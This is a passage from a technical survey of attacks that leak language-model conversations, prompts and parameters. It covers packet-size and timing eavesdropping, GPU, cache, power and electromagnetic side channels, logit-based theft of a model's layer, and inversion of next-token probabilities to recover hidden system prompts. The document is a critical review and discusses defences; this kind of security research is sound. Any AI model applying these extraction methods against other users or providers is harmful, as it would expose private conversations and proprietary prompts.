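where t is the time per token. If the first token takes 0.3 seconds and each later one takes 0.02 seconds, an answer that finishes after 4.3 seconds has about 201 tokens. The same sentence needs more tokens in some languages than in others, and a model that classifies a text may explain some verdicts at greater length. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, used token counts to infer the target language of a translation with more than 75 percent precision, and the result of a classification with more than 70 percent. Turning off streaming would not prevent this, because an eavesdropper could still measure the total time.

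### Finding one topic among thousands of conversations

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out everyone who asked a chatbot about a particular subject. They chose the legality of money laundering and wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained three types of classifier to recognise the topic from packet sizes, the gaps between packets, or both. The final test used 20 versions of the question that had been kept out of training.

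The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. With the best classifier for each model, 13 of the 28 models had an AUPRC of 98 percent or more. Google's Gemini models scored between 82 and 84 percent, and Amazon's Nova models between 71 and 78 percent. Packet sizes usually carried most of the information. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave an AUPRC of 100 percent, while delays alone gave no more than 64 percent.

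These scores come from an easier task than real surveillance, since almost half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering. If there are R unrelated conversations for every one on the topic, precision is

TPR / (TPR + R · FPR).

Suppose there are 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target conversation, and the classifier catches half of the targets. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, it raises 200 false alarms for every correct detection, so precision is about 0.5 percent. With a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, precision rises to 33 percent. To reach 90 percent precision, the classifier can wrongly flag only about one in 180,000 unrelated conversations.

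McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio of 10,000 to one. They report 100 percent precision for 17 models when catching 20 percent of target conversations, and for eight of those models when catching half. At that precision, a government could flag people with almost no false alarms.

The projection rests on too little data to establish this. Four models had exactly 10.5 percent precision at 50 percent recall. By the formula above, this corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,350 unrelated conversations. That number is almost exactly a fifth of the Quora questions, so the test set seems to have contained about 2,350 unrelated conversations, and "100 percent" means that none of them triggered a false alarm. But a classifier with a true false positive rate of one in 780 would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing no false alarms on such a test. Its precision at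 20 percent recall would be only about 1.5 percent. Microsoft acknowledges that the volume and diversity of the data limit these projections.

The 100 target questions were also very similar. Most asked whether money laundering is illegal, so a classifier may have learned to recognise one stock answer and might do worse on a broader subject such as political protest. But a determined eavesdropper could collect far more data, and in a larger experiment with about 121,000 recordings from one model, the attack kept improving as the training data grew. Watching the same user over several conversations would also help, because repeated false alarms about one person are less likely than a single one.

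### Padding, batching and fake packets

A provider can pad packets, send tokens in batches, or insert fake packets between the real ones. Wei and colleagues measured how often an eavesdropper still identified the right question out of 50, and McDonald and Bar Or measured the change in area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

| Defence | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Padding text to 1,024 bytes (Wei and colleagues) | Accuracy falls to 2 percent, the same as guessing | 230 times as many bytes of text |
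| Random padding of up to 48 bytes (same tests, REST) | Accuracy falls from 100 percent to between 27 and 34 percent | Up to 8.7 times as many bytes of text |
| Combining the tokens from 20 steps (same tests, REST) | Accuracy falls from 100 to 52 percent | Text appears in larger, less frequent chunks |
| Random padding (McDonald and Bar Or) | AUPRC falls from 97.5 to 92.9 percent | Extra bytes in every message |
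| Batches of five tokens (same study) | AUPRC falls from 98.2 to 94.8 percent | Text appears in larger, less frequent chunks |
| Fake packets (same study) | AUPRC falls from 98.1 to 93.3 percent | Two to three times as much traffic |

REST was the hardest to protect of the three speculative decoding systems tested. Random padding brought the attack's accuracy on the other two close to guessing. McDonald and Bar Or's figures are for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was hard to protect. In their simulation, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most models. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack on them still had an AUPRC of 99 percent.

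Batching tokens can fail as a defense because the size of a batch may reveal both the number of tokens and their combined length. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from DeepSeek's API. Each token came with 264 bytes of packaging, so an 804-byte packet had to contain three tokens with a total of 12 characters (804 − 3 × 264 = 12).

Padding to a constant size increases traffic by less than the factor of 230 that Wei and colleagues give, because they counted only the text and not the rest of each packet. On the DeepSeek interface, padding a four-letter token to 1,024 bytes would increase the packet from 268 to 1,288 bytes, less than a fivefold increase. An answer sent in 500 such packets would total about 0.6 megabytes, which is smaller than many photographs.

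Packets of equal size still reveal their number and timing. To promise that traffic reveals nothing about an answer, a provider would have to send equal-sized packets at equal intervals and take the same time to send every answer. A provider could instead promise only to limit the leak, for example by adding differentially private noise to the traffic.

### What the providers' fixes cover

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November, after several had deployed fixes. OpenAI and xAI deployed theirs in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" that contains random text of varying length, and Microsoft copied the idea for the models it hosts on its Azure cloud service. Mistral used a field called "p", as Cloudflare had done. Other providers declined to act or never replied.

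Microsoft tested its own fix and considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical. Attacks on padded traffic still had an AUPRC of 92.9 percent, but an attack with a score in that range can have very low precision when target conversations are rare. In the main experiment, the attack on Azure's unpadded GPT-4o mini had an AUPRC of 93.4 percent and a projected precision of only 2.3 percent at 10 percent recall. Microsoft's judgement is reasonable for the attacks tested, although it depends on the same small test and on eavesdroppers not developing better classifiers.

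A provider's fix may also protect only the connection that the provider controls. Many companies build chatbots on somebody else's model. Their server receives the answer, removes any padding and often sends the text to the user one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect with a classifier that chose among ten medical topics. Its accuracy was 73.0 percent on traffic from OpenAI's API, which grouped tokens together, and 92.0 percent on traffic from a chatbot that used OpenAI's models and passed the answers on token by token. In a simulation where the model's server padded its messages but the chatbot did not, accuracy was 91.6 percent.

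Zhang and colleagues published their paper in October 2025, but they name Cloudflare as the only company that claimed to pad API traffic, so they probably tested OpenAI's API before the August fix. The chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves were better protected. They sent padded batches of several thousand bytes, and Zhang and colleagues did not list them as vulnerable.

They also tried to recover whole conversations. Their program finds recorded conversations with similar traffic, has a language model write an answer that matches the observed token lengths, and then guesses the user's prompt. They reported an average success rate of 95 percent, but they counted a recovery as successful if it was at least 50 percent similar in meaning to the original. The victims' conversations also came from the same medical and legal collections as the attacker's examples, so the figure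 is a poor guide to how much an eavesdropper could learn from an unfamiliar conversation.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published 60,000 recorded conversations with ten open models. A classifier used packet sizes and timing to identify which of six kinds of request a user had made, with an average accuracy of 76.7 percent, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. It also identified which of the ten models was answering, with 97.7 percent accuracy. The models were downloaded copies, so these results do not show how well the fixes at OpenAI, Microsoft and the others work.

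The benchmark also covers teams of AI agents, which call a model repeatedly as they work on a shared task. Classifiers could tell ten kinds of task apart with up to 90.7 percent accuracy, and could still detect the task from only one agent's traffic. Tasks differ in the number and length of their calls and in the time between them. Padding individual tokens would leave much of that pattern visible.

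## Leaks measured on the machine itself: memory, processor activity and power

People often run language models on their own computers for privacy, since they then send nothing over a network for an eavesdropper to record. Customers who rent part of a server are promised that the hardware and operating system will keep other programs out of their memory. Both promises cover direct reading of the data but leave out the side effects of computing with it, such as which parts of memory a program uses and how much power the chip draws.

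What an attacker can measure depends on their access. An ordinary program on the same machine can time its own memory accesses, and whoever controls the machine can see which areas of memory another program uses. Someone holding a probe near the chip can record its electromagnetic emissions without running any software on it.

### Data left behind in GPU memory

In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors (GPUs) from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. Most language models run on GPUs. The affected chips have a small, fast working area called local memory, which they did not clear between programs. An attacker's program could therefore copy whatever the previous program had left there. On one AMD chip, this leaked about 181 megabytes for each question to a 7-billion-parameter model, enough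 to reconstruct the answer.

Clearing local memory between programs removes this leak completely. The other leaks are harder to fix because they come from the computation itself.

### Recovering text from the processor's cache

Programs with separate memory still share the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data (unrelated to a language model's KV cache). Reading from this cache is faster than reading from main memory, so a program can time its own reads to find out what other programs have been doing.

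Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, used this to recover answers from models running on laptops and desktops. A model produces each token as a number, and the program looks that number up in a table to get the text. The lookup takes place on the main processor even if the model runs on a GPU. Each token's entry has its own address, so the part of the cache that the lookup disturbs depends on the token. The attack has three steps:

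1. Detect a lookup. The attacker's program repeatedly removes the lookup code from the cache and times how long it takes to read it back. Programs share one copy of this code, so a fast read means that the victim has just used it.
2. Fill all 64 sections of the core's smallest data cache with the attacker's own data.
3. A few microseconds later, read that data back. A slow read means that the victim's lookup pushed the attacker's data out of that section.

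If each table entry takes E bytes, token number r affects section

c = ⌊(r · E mod 4096) / 64⌋.

If each entry takes 40 bytes, for example, tokens 1,000 and 1,001 both fall in section 49, and token 1,002 falls in section 50. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each section holds about 2,000, so a single measurement does little to identify the token. A classifier that tried to identify tokens one at a time was less than 1 percent accurate.

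Weiss and colleagues therefore sorted the tokens into 64 groups with similar cache patterns and trained a language model to translate a sequence of groups into text. Knowing the group gives at most 6 bits, but identifying one token out of 32,000 takes about 15. The language model has to fill in the rest using patterns it learned from ordinary text.

For general conversations, another language model judged that 57 to 87 percent of the reconstructed answers had the same meaning as the originals. Its standard was lenient, since it accepted an opening about "cyanobacteria and fungi" in place of one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome because the rest of the sentence matched. These tests also combined existing texts with cache measurements collected separately for each token. In a live test on OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own machines, the success rate for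 the opening of an answer was 30 percent, compared with 62 percent in the corresponding controlled test.

The attacker's program must run on the same physical core as the victim's, which is possible when the processor runs two threads per core. It must also be able to query the model to learn which cache patterns go with which tokens. Learning this took as few as 250 queries and six minutes. The patterns change whenever the model's program restarts, and training the translation models took up to six hours for the opening of an answer and four days for the rest, so frequent restarts would make the attack much more laborious. Turning off the second thread blocks the attack, but Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25 to 35 percent.

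On a personal computer, a malicious program running under the user's own account may have easier methods of stealing a conversation, such as opening the saved chat history. The cache attack matters more when the operating system blocks those methods, for example because the program runs under a different account.

### Why skipping unnecessary work reveals the input

Looking up a word depends on the token by its nature, but a model's main calculations need not. In a conventional "dense" model, the program reads every parameter for every token, in the same order whatever the text. For instance, part of each layer computes a sum

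y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ,

where aᵢ is how strongly neuron i responds to the current token and wᵢ is a list of stored weights. If aᵢ is zero, the term contributes nothing, and a faster program doesn't read wᵢ at all. The set of weights that it does read then depends on the token. An observer who can see which weights the program reads learns one bit per neuron, so 15 neurons could in principle distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tokens, slightly more than the whole vocabulary of Llama 2.

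Other shortcuts have the same weakness. Sparse attention reads the stored results only for earlier tokens that seem relevant to the current one. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Some networks stop early when the input is easy. Each shortcut saves time by treating inputs differently, so someone who observes memory use, running time or power may be able to tell the inputs apart.

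### Sparse attention on a shared GPU

In *SPARLEAK*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) attacked sparse attention from a second program on the same Nvidia L20, a data-centre GPU. The victim was a service that placed the same public instructions before every private question. The question affected which parts of the instructions the model used. Replacing "obesity" with "asthma" in an otherwise identical query visibly changed the pattern.

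The spy program cannot observe these reads, but it competes with the victim for space in the GPU's cache and translation buffer. The translation buffer records where recently used pages of memory are. While the model processes the question, the spy measures how often the victim pushes its data out of the cache. While the model writes the answer, the spy checks the translation buffer at each token to find which pages the model has used. Classifiers trained on earlier measurements then infer the content.

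The attack picked the right illness out of 60 between 80.5 and 98.8 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of sparse attention. Its average accuracy across all the attributes tested, such as age, legal topic and company name, was 90.9 percent. It also recovered 87.3 percent of the tokens in the answers.

These figures were obtained under conditions that favoured the attacker. The medical questions were generated templates filled in with a patient's details, so they varied less than real questions would. The classifier for answers chose only among tokens from a list prepared in advance for the same kind of task. The attacker knew the public instructions and had calibrated the measurements on the victim's GPU, and the GPU's memory layout had to stay the same afterwards. Knowing the model's parameters mattered less, since average accuracy on either task fell by no more than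 about 1.5 percentage points when the attacker instead trained the classifiers by sending queries to the target.

Page size could also limit the attack. Chen and colleagues give a page size of 64 kilobytes to 2 megabytes and say one token takes up 10 to 30 kilobytes in each layer, so a page could hold from 2 to 200 tokens. However, they tested pages of only up to 20 tokens. At 20, accuracy on the medical questions dropped to 57 percent, but adding a step that estimates the pattern inside each page recovered much of the lost accuracy.

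Adding randomness is a poor defence against this attack. Replacing 30 percent of the selected tokens with random ones reduced the attack's success against Llama 3 from 90 to 73 percent, but it also cut a standard measure of answer quality from 0.48 to 0.16. If the hardware supports it, giving each customer a separate part of the cache and translation buffer would block the attack without changing the answers.

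### A power reading that crosses partitions

Nvidia's A100, another data-centre GPU, can be divided into partitions with their own memory and computing units. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that power draw still leaked information between partitions, because any user of their machine could read it for the whole chip, including the victim's partition.

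The attack targeted the recurrent state, a fixed-size numerical summary of the conversation that some recent models keep in place of part of the KV cache. Deleting a fact from the visible text does not delete it from this summary. A classifier given 0.17 percent of the numbers in a Qwen model's state identified, in 84 to 89 percent of cases, which of four private conditions a user had mentioned. After 24 more turns about public matters, it was still right 42 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for matched conversations in which the fact had been replaced.

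To detect such information through power, Fu and colleagues used Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, which combines a recurrent state with experts. The state influences which experts the model uses, even for a harmless public request. They ran the victim's session in a batch with 15 copies of a known session. The copies all used the same 6 experts in each of 40 layers for each of 8 tokens, which makes 40 × 8 × 6 = 1,920 expert computations. The victim's session added one more each time it needed an expert that the copies did not, so the total was

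1,920 + Z,

where Z ranged from 209 to 465 in a preliminary test. A larger Z makes the batch take longer, and the attacker can see when it ends because the power drops. Repeating this with four known sessions gives four estimates of how much the victim's session differs from them, and a statistical model converts these into a guess at the user's age.

For 60 fictional authors, the age guesses were off by 7.8 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the typical age. Only the recurrent state came from the private conversation in that test, and the average error rose to 9.6 years when the service kept everything from the conversation, as a real one would. The attacker also needed permission to add requests to the victim's session, control over the batch and about five minutes of measurements per person. A service that let one customer do this to another would already have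 a serious access problem. The experiment is better evidence that partitioning leaves power readings exposed than that strangers can learn much from them. The operator can stop this attack by hiding the readings from customers, which Nvidia had recommended for partitioned GPUs after an earlier attack.

### When the attacker controls the machine

The operator of a machine can measure much more. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, attacked a model protected by Intel's TDX, a form of confidential computing that still leaves the operator in charge of allocating memory. The attack exploits a program that skips inactive neurons:

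1. As the model loads, the operator watches which parts of the disk the protected program requests and which pages of memory it uses next. This shows where each neuron's weights are.
2. The operator blocks access to the pages for up to 100 neurons in the first layer. When the program tries to read one, it pauses and notifies the operator, who records the event and restores access.
3. Later, the operator runs a copy of the model and lists the possible tokens at each position, starting with the most likely. The first one that activates the same neurons is taken as the answer.

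The weights of one neuron take up 6 to 8 kilobytes and a memory page holds 4 kilobytes, so a page can reveal a single neuron's activity. With 100 neurons, the attack recovered prompts and answers almost perfectly for all five models and five collections of text, and slowed the program by only 3.7 to 7.2 percent. With fewer neurons, it sometimes replaced a word with another plausible one. In one example with 40 neurons, "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001". The operator did not need to send the service any queries.

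The models under attack ran on the main processor using PowerInfer, a program designed to skip inactive neurons. Three of the five models naturally produce exact zeros. For the other two, Llama 2 and Gemma, Jo and colleagues added a rule that discarded the weaker half of the activations. They also tested a setup in which the most active half of the neurons ran on a GPU, where the operator could not observe them. The attack still recovered the text perfectly for three models with only 50 neurons, but for OPT-6.7b it scored 0.03 out of 1 even with 400.

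Turning off the shortcut removes this leak but slows the model; Jo and colleagues cite speedups of up to a factor of two from skipping neurons. Shuffling the weights in an encrypted model file would slow it less, but an operator who could send queries might learn the new arrangement. To cover this attack, a provider would have to promise that the program's memory accesses do not depend on the text, as well as that nobody can read its memory.

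### Inferring training data from hardware behaviour

Hardware measurements may also reveal something about training data, even if the attacker never sees the model's output. *TRANSCOPE* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, GATEBLEED (2025), which inferred with 81 percent accuracy whether an example was in the training data. It relied on a matrix-multiplication unit in recent Intel server processors that powers down when idle and responds more slowly after waking. Some networks do less computation when a prediction is confident, and their predictions tend to be more confident for training examples. The unit's delays can therefore differ between training examples and other inputs.

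Most language models do the same amount of work for every input of a given length, so GATEBLEED has nothing to measure. Kalyanapu and colleagues found that total running times for familiar and unfamiliar inputs differed by at most 1.2 percent. Their method, TranScope, instead reads the processor's built-in counters of events such as cache misses. Reading them requires administrator privileges, but the intended user is an auditor who runs a downloaded model on their own machine, perhaps to investigate a suspected copyright violation.

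They trace the signal to the tokenizer. Words that were common in its training data tend to have low token numbers that are close together, so their entries are also close together in memory. In their example, "China" and "virus" are 283 numbers apart, or about 0.9 megabytes at 3,072 bytes per entry, while "Kyiv" and "invasion" are 9,427 apart, or about 29 megabytes. Reading entries that are far apart causes more misses in the translation buffer, which the counters record even though the total time barely changes.

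Intel reproduced the measurements, and Kalyanapu and colleagues report up to 99.8 percent accuracy. But their experiments compared film reviews with random strings of tokens, and medical research with office emails. Recognising an unfamiliar kind of text, which they explicitly treat as equivalent to membership inference, is much easier than telling a review in the training data from a similar one that was left out.

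Their explanation also suggests that the method could not do the harder task, because the positions of the entries depend only on the text and the tokenizer. Two reviews with the same sorts of words would leave similar traces, even if the model had trained on only one of them. Anyone with a copy of the tokenizer could also calculate the distances without measuring the hardware. In a further test, a 2019 *New York Times* article caused fewer memory reads than articles published after the model's training cutoff. But later articles contain new names and subjects, so this would be weak evidence in a copyright case.

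### How power draw depends on data

Moving and changing bits takes energy, so a chip's power draw depends slightly on the numbers it processes. A simple model is

P = a · HW(x) + noise,

where a is a constant and HW(x), the Hamming weight, is the number of 1s in the binary form of x. The number 7 is 00000111 in binary and has a weight of 3, whereas 8 is 00001000 and has a weight of 1. Processing a 7 therefore takes slightly more power. On real chips the draw often depends on how many bits change from one value to the next, but the principle is the same.

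The noise is usually much larger than the signal, but if a device repeats the calculation with the same secret, an attacker can average the recordings, called traces. Averaging n traces divides the standard deviation of independent noise by √n. Suppose a is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the secret has a weight of either 3 or 5. The attacker chooses whichever weight is closer to the average.

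| Traces averaged | Spread of remaining noise | Chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 54 percent |
| 100 | 1 | 84 percent |
| 400 | 0.5 | 98 percent |
| 900 | 0.33 | 99.9 percent |

Constant-time code does not prevent this kind of attack, because a program can take the same steps in the same time for every input and still process different numbers.

Fu and colleagues demonstrated this with the recurrent state. They programmed a small test chip to perform one part of a layer's calculation on a fixed schedule, so that only the values in the private state varied. From the power traces, a classifier identified which of four conditions a person had mentioned in 51 of 64 cases and which of four secret words in 42 of 64. Guessing would get about 16 right in each test. Results were nearly as good for each block of measurements, which averaged 25 complete runs with 64 repetitions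 of every step. The chip ran at 10 megahertz, hundreds of times slower than a commercial processor, and ran no other work, so the experiment does not show that the same signal would be readable on a busy GPU.

### Listening to a Raspberry Pi

Changing currents also produce electromagnetic emissions, which a probe can pick up without a connection to the device's power supply. The best-known early attack of this kind on neural networks is CSI NN, published in 2019 by Lejla Batina and three colleagues. They used power and electromagnetic traces to work out the design of a network on a small microcontroller. More recent attacks target the user's data instead of the model's design.

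Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, a group that includes Batina, placed a probe against the circuit board of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. It was running a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. They recorded the last step before each token, in which the model multiplies its internal summary h, a list of 2,048 numbers, by a large matrix W:

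z = W · h.

The result z contains a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. The multiplication takes about 22 milliseconds, and its emissions vary with h.

An attacker cannot average traces if the victim generates a word only once. Alhalawani and colleagues instead converted traces to pictures of frequency over time and trained an image-recognition network on them, using about 1,700 labelled traces for each of 50 words, most of them medical. The network identified the word from a single new trace 97.2 percent of the time.

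A second attack estimated h from the trace and multiplied it by W, which is public, to rank the whole vocabulary. For the same 50 words, it ranked the right token first 94.3 percent of the time. For 25 words that were not in the training traces, the best version never ranked the right token in the top five, but ranked it in the top hundred 67 percent of the time. That could suggest the subject of a conversation, but the attack is far from being able to read arbitrary text.

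Because h also depends on everything the model has read, the third attack tried to recover the user's prompt from it. It reproduced the prompt's key word in 88.7 percent of 1,024 tests. But every prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by that word, and the attack took its measurement while the model was producing the word. The attack recognised a request to repeat something without having been trained on that wording, but the tests are little guide to how well it would recover an ordinary question.

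Alhalawani and colleagues also fixed the processor's speed and used an electrical signal from the device to mark the start of each multiplication. They suggest that an attacker could find the starting point from the shape of the trace, and could prepare for different conditions by recording over several sessions. As defences, they propose shielding the device, randomising the order of calculations, or masking, which splits each secret number into random parts so that no single part depends on the secret. They did not test these defences on the model.

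### Membership inference from power traces

*Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) uses power measurements to infer whether a record was in a model's training data. Small devices often output only a decision, or nothing at all, which rules out membership attacks that read the model's confidence from its output. But the device still performs the calculations that determine the confidence, and they affect its power draw.

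The attacker trains substitute models on similar data and runs them on an identical device. Because the attacker knows which examples each substitute trained on, they can find the parts of the trace that differ most between those examples and others. These parts tend to be near the final decision. The attacker then trains a classifier on them and applies it to a trace from the real device to infer whether an example was in the training data. To do this, they must be able to submit that example and know its correct label and the model's design.

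On two microcontrollers running small image classifiers, the attack reached an AUC of up to 0.907. In 11 of 16 settings, it beat an attack that used the predicted label. It worked best against models that were already vulnerable to an ordinary attack on their confidence scores, so training methods that reduce memorisation should help against both. A valid differential privacy guarantee for a model's parameters would also protect against this attack, provided the device used no other private training data, because the power trace would then be just another result of running the trained model.

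### Busy servers and shared chips

Several of these attacks worked on data-centre hardware, including the L20, the partitioned A100 and an Intel server with TDX. But on a commercial service, the attacker would also have to cope with many users' requests at once.

For a program that skips neurons, batching can hide individual users. Suppose a neuron is active for 10 percent of tokens, and a server processes one token from each of 32 users together, reading each neuron's weights once if anybody needs them. If the tokens are independent, the server reads those weights with probability

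1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97 percent.

An attacker who sees the read then learns almost nothing about any one user. Skipping neurons also saves almost no memory reads in that case, so the shortcut is most useful with a single user, which is also when it leaks most. Jo and colleagues assumed that each user had a separate protected machine. This is a sensible way to isolate customers, but it means that other people's requests no longer mask a user's memory reads.

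Sparse attention is different because batching does not merge the results stored for each user's conversation. But SparLeak watches the public instructions that all requests share, so if the server answered several questions at once, their reads would fall on the same pages and the spy would have to separate them. Chen and colleagues report that the attack kept more than 90 percent of its effectiveness under realistic system noise and changes to the model. The spy must still share an unpartitioned GPU with the victim, which a customer cannot do if the provider gives each one a whole GPU.

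## What output probabilities reveal about models and prompts

An operator can hide power readings from customers, but model providers have often returned each word's probability as part of the service, because customers use the probabilities to judge a model's confidence or compare possible answers. Providers keep their models' parameters secret, and companies that build chatbots often want to keep their system prompts secret. Anyone who collects enough of these probabilities can calculate part of the parameters or the system prompt.

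### Logits and log-probabilities

A language model ends each step with the multiplication that the Raspberry Pi attack recorded, z = W · h. The internal summary h, or hidden vector, has d numbers, and d is called the model's width. The matrix W has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, and the scores in z are called logits. The model turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

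pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_V)).

Services usually return the natural logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability or logprob. A token with a probability of 50 percent has a logprob of −0.69. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_V)).

The last term is the same for every token, so the difference between two logprobs equals the difference between the two logits.

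### Why the scores reveal the model's width

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. On the Raspberry Pi, for example, each list of 128,256 scores contained at most 2,048 independent numbers. Suppose an attacker collects the logits for n prompts and puts them side by side in a matrix:

Z = [z₁ … zₙ] = W · [h₁ … hₙ].

The rank of a matrix is the number of columns left after removing any that are combinations of the others. Every column of Z is a combination of the d columns of W, so the rank of Z cannot exceed d. As the attacker adds varied prompts, the rank rises to d and then stops.

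A toy model has five words and d = 2, and its hidden vectors for three prompts are (3, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 5). The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table.

| Word | Row of W | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| milk | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| cake | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| jam | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 15 |
| salt | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 0 |

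The third set of scores equals the first plus twice the second. Further prompts would also give combinations of the first two sets, so the attacker learns that d is 2. The attacker could also have calculated three of the five scores in the third set from the other two. If the third set is a times the first plus b times the second, the scores for "tea" and "milk" give 3a + b = 5 and a + 2b = 5, so a = 1 and b = 2, which determine the other three scores.

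If the service returns logprobs, the attacker subtracts the value for "tea" from the others in each column. This cancels the unknown constant, and the third column is still the first plus twice the second.

The attacker can also recover W multiplied by an unknown d × d matrix. The scores don't determine W exactly because, for example, doubling its first column and halving the first number in every hidden vector would produce the same scores.

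### Extracting a layer from commercial models

In early 2024, commercial services did not return every score. OpenAI returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens, but also let customers set a logit bias, a number added to a token's logit to encourage or suppress it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, combined the two features. They added a large bias B to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the usual favourite, R. If y is a returned logprob, then

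zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

Each request reveals four scores, so getting scores for a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests per prompt. Finding only the model's width, d, takes fewer requests because the attacker needs scores for just over d tokens per prompt.

With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting W |
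|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same leak. They calculated from nearly 6,000 responses that the width of gpt-3.5-turbo was at most about 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted responses would raise the estimate. Outsiders cannot check that guess because OpenAI asked Carlini's group not to publish the number.

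The stolen layer is a small part of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. A model's width is a clue to its size, but a weak one for a mixture of experts. The attack matters more because it shows that a model behind an API is not necessarily safe. It used only documented features of the service, without timing or any other side channel.

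OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini's group warned them, which blocked the attack or made it more expensive. Accounts differ on what providers still return. In October 2025, Finlayson's group wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to logprobs, and only for a few models. A 2026 paper from Apple, described below, states that many leading models' APIs expose the top 20 logprobs.

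### Recovering a hidden prompt

The probabilities a model assigns to the next token also depend on all the preceding text. Morris, Zhao and colleagues replaced one word near the start of Wikipedia passages with a synonym (*Language Model Inversion*, 2023). The effect on the most likely next tokens faded further into the passage, but small differences remained in the probabilities of unlikely ones.

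An inverter is a model trained to turn another model's next-token probabilities back into the prompt that produced them. One inverter was trained on 2.3 million prompts, each paired with the 32,000 next-token probabilities that Llama 2 produced for it. On new prompts from the same collection, it recovered 27 percent word for word from the basic version of Llama 2 and 23 percent from the chat version. None of 20 handwritten tricks for getting the chat version to reveal its prompt produced an exact copy. Training a model to refuse such requests offers little protection against an attacker who can see the probabilities.

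Many of the errors involved names. One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck had won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The inverter produced a similar question about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved the attack by using the low-rank structure. As in the toy example, about d scores determine all the rest, so the attack can shrink each list of probabilities to roughly d numbers without losing information. This let it use the probabilities from 16 or more steps of the answer, where earlier work had used one. More steps help because part of the prompt may not affect the output until later in the answer.

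The attack exactly recovered 51 percent of prompts in the main collection from Llama 2's chat version, up from 23 percent. For programming prompts of a kind absent from the training data, it recovered 60 percent, compared with 17 percent for the best earlier method. The attack was less successful against the newer Llama 3, recovering 33 percent of prompts in the main collection and 22 percent of programming prompts.

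System prompts, the most likely targets, were much harder to recover. On a word-overlap score with a maximum of 100, the attack reached 34 and 38 on two collections of system prompts, compared with 89 on ordinary prompts. Training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 44 and 51, high enough for the recovered text to suggest a prompt's subject but not to reproduce the prompt.

Training the inverter is also a large obstacle to attacking a commercial model. An inverter trained on one model worked poorly on others, so the attacker would need examples from the target itself. Nazir and colleagues estimate that each step would take about 4,600 logprobs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, or about 147 billion for two million training prompts with 16 steps each. The published results come from open models that the researchers ran themselves, which gave them direct access to every probability.

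Probabilities can also reveal details of an image. In the Apple paper *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three models pictures of simple shapes and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly revealed things that affected the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. With more of the top scores, a simple classifier could also reliably tell the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned, and something about the other objects. Some of this information was available from the top 20 scores alone. The classifier had learned from thousands of labelled pictures of the same kind, so an attacker would need similar examples as well as access to the scores for somebody else's picture. Still, a service that publishes a confidence score with each one-word answer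 may disclose more about a private photograph than the answer does.

### Identifying a model from its outputs

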